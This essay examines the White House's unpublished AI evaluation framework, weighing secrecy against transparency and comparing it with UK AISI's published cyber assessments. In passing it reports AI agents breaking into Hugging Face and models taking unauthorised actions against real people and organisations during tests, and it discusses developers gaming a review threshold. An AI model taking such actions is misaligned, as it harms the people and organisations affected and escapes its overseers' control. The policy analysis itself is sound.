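On Monday 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by its deadline. The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that the administration would not release it. When Axios asked about this, the White House official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported that officials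 also told the companies they planned a public event later that month to promote the framework.

Much of the outline leaked within a day. The table combines the order with the account in Axios' *Scoop*, which came from several people briefed on the meetings. The last column gives a judgement about each item.

| Item | Status under the order | What leaked | Danger in publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
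| Benchmark tasks and method | Classified | Nothing | High if they use unpatched flaws or secret intelligence |
| Threshold for a covered model | Probably classified | Nothing | Moderate, since a developer could aim just below it |
| General definition of a covered model | Not classified | Closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk | Very low |
| Terms of the 30-day review | Not classified | Secure storage, access logs and limits on employees' access | Low for the outline, higher for the security arrangements |
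| Who carries out the review | Not classified | Officials from several offices | Very low |
| Trusted partners | Not classified | No names | Some for the names, very low for the selection criteria |

The names of trusted partners are the hardest item to judge. Thieves could use a published list to learn which organisations hold a powerful model before its release, but the public could also use it to see whether officials had favoured their friends. Publishing the selection criteria would help the public check for favouritism without adding to the risk of theft.

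On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the review, along with similar records on a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. None of the four had produced any records by 1 September, when it asked a court to speed up the process.

The first release came by 15 September and ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the useful content blacked out, apart from evidence that Kratsios and another senior official, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement that month. But by early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's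 office had written that it would not produce key documents. No public version of the framework appears to have been released by early December.

### The case for secrecy

The people who made these decisions gave few reasons. Semafor asked the White House why it was withholding the framework and got no reply. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* (2026) reports the White House's argument that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. The *Journal* linked the halt in CAISI's reports to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

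The strongest models can now find unknown flaws in software, so a realistic cyber test may uncover a new way to attack software that people use. The test tasks could also reveal intelligence if the NSA builds them from techniques it has seen foreign governments use.

Hickok (2026), an opponent of the order, gives the clearest statement of the argument for a classified benchmark. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok acknowledges that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. An attacker who knew what the test missed would know where to look for a model's unnoticed abilities.

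A public benchmark could also help developers avoid review. A company that knew the tasks and the threshold could train its model to score just below the threshold, the kind of rigging that UK AISI has worried about. This argument is weaker here than it would be for a compulsory review, because a company that dislikes a voluntary review can stay out. The order also allows agencies to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies best placed to game the test may learn something about it anyway.

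Staying out could carry risks, though. Caleb Withers, also commenting for CNAS, expected developers to keep in mind the rewards and penalties available to the government. They saw an example ten days after the order, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department did not lift the controls completely until 30 June. A company might well prefer staying just under a known threshold to refusing the government openly, which is a fair reason to keep the threshold secret.

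None of this explains why the rest of the framework is secret. A general definition of a covered model doesn't describe a flaw or a test, and reading a rule about who may submit a model doesn't help a company game it. The White House official's remark to Axios did not mention any danger in publishing the framework. Sanders suggested that a classified process gives officials more leeway to decide which models to cover. That leeway could be useful when technology changes quickly, but secrecy also makes inconsistent or political decisions harder to detect.

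### The case against it

Budd's argument was about research, while the others were mainly about power and trust and came from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A revised version of that bill had not become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

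The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is usually hostile to regulation, made the most detailed case against the framework's secrecy. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argued that an evaluation is meant to provide a second opinion on a company's claim that its model is safe, but outsiders cannot tell who the evaluators are, whether their assumptions are sound or whether they are competent. Critics can suspect favouritism when the evaluators approve a model or a grudge when they block one. Londoño accepted that evaluators should not publish anything that would help with a cyberattack, but thought that "specific, targeted restrictions" could deal with this. He thought the definitions and evaluation criteria were safe to publish.

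The definitions are probably safe to publish. It is less clear that the criteria are, because a precise enough criterion for cyber ability is a threshold, and the government has a reasonable case for keeping that threshold secret.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that only a handful of companies had been briefed. Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, and some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Companies may not volunteer if they don't know what they would be agreeing to, so secrecy could reduce how many models the government gets to test.

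Even the companies that were shown the rules did not know them very well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text, so they were essentially relying on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". A company's lawyers would find it hard to plan a release around such a vague definition.

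Five senators raised a different problem on 3 August, in a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They argued that customers and allies who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may switch to Chinese ones. As evidence, they said a Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic. Share prices move for many reasons, so this shows little by itself, but the argument about predictability is sensible. The senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, which would let the public read the rules and Congress see the rest.

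The framework also covers only closed models, which fits badly with the government's worries about China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models. As of August, a strong American closed model might be reviewed privately without any public assessment, while Kimi K3 had received only a public assessment.

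### What a redacted summary would fix

The administration could publish a summary of the framework and of each evaluation, with the dangerous parts removed. Several of its critics would accept something like this. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups from the left and right wrote to Trump on 9 September that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework. They asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

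Smaller developers would gain the most from a summary. A few pages could tell them which models the government wants to see, how to submit one, what happens during the 30 days and who can see their secrets. But if the framework really doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", a summary couldn't clarify those terms, and a company with a borderline model would still have to ask.

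A summary with the model's name, its score, the kind of task and the main limitations would give Budd most of what the letter asked for. It would be about as informative as the reports CAISI used to publish. Outside researchers still couldn't run the classified benchmark or build on its method, so some research value would be lost.

A summary would not provide the outside check that Londoño wanted, because readers would have to trust that the same officials had tested the model competently and cut only what was dangerous. An outside check requires someone independent to read the full version. Hickok noted that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. That office, or a congressional committee with clearance, could read a classified evaluation and say publicly whether the summary was fair. STREAM proposes the same remedy for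 company reports.

A summary would not satisfy Trahan either, whose objection is to who runs the process. It would meet only half of McGuire's objection, since the rules would no longer be secret but would still be voluntary. It would reduce suspicions of favouritism only if it explained how officials choose trusted partners. It also could not fill gaps in the rules themselves. Axios reported that the final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Publication would have let outsiders point out that gap in August.

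Redaction achieves little when officials black out almost everything, as the 132 pages show. A summary written for the public would be more useful and would probably attract less suspicion. Marcus joked that conspiracy theorists might start to wonder what the government was hiding.

### What Britain published about similar models

UK AISI had access to many of the same models and kept publishing. The table compares what the two governments told the public, mostly in the second half of 2026. It includes the US restrictions from June because they concern the same models.

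| Model | American government | British government |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Restricted access in June over a security concern that it did not disclose at the time | Reported in August that the model took 17 actions against real people and organisations during a test |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit access in June; no known public assessment | Reported two such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, and later its failure on the Zero Energy range |
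| Kimi K3 | Joint assessment in July | Joint assessment in July |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | No known public assessment | Reported in December that both solved Zero Energy in every completed run |

CAISI was still testing models, so the American column doesn't mean that officials learned nothing. The centre and its partners also published work on other subjects, such as the DualChem results and the draft guidance on uplift. The clearest difference between the two countries is in government assessments of the strongest American models' cyber abilities, which Britain published with the models named.

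This is good evidence that the halt went further than safety required. The British reports gave scores, caveats and general descriptions of the tests, while UK AISI kept the working details of its networks private. Commercial confidentiality doesn't convincingly explain the halt either, at least once the models were on sale and Britain had named them. A general need for silence is even harder to square with the Kimi K3 assessment, in which CAISI itself described the range, its size and its weaknesses. If those details were safe to publish with a Chinese model's score, they would have been equally safe to publish with an American model's.

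The comparison has limits. UK AISI might have misjudged the risk, and the mistake would be hard to detect because attackers don't usually say which report gave them an idea. The two governments also use their tests for different purposes. UK AISI doesn't set a threshold for review, so a developer has less to gain from gaming its results. The NSA may also test against flaws and techniques that UK AISI never uses. The British example therefore supports publishing results and outlines, but not the American benchmark or its threshold.

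The closest British equivalent to the unpublished framework is the AI Safety Institute's statement of February 2024. The statement doesn't set terms for a 30-day review, but a small company could read it before deciding whether to cooperate. Two years later, an American company without an invitation to the White House could not read the framework before making the same decision.
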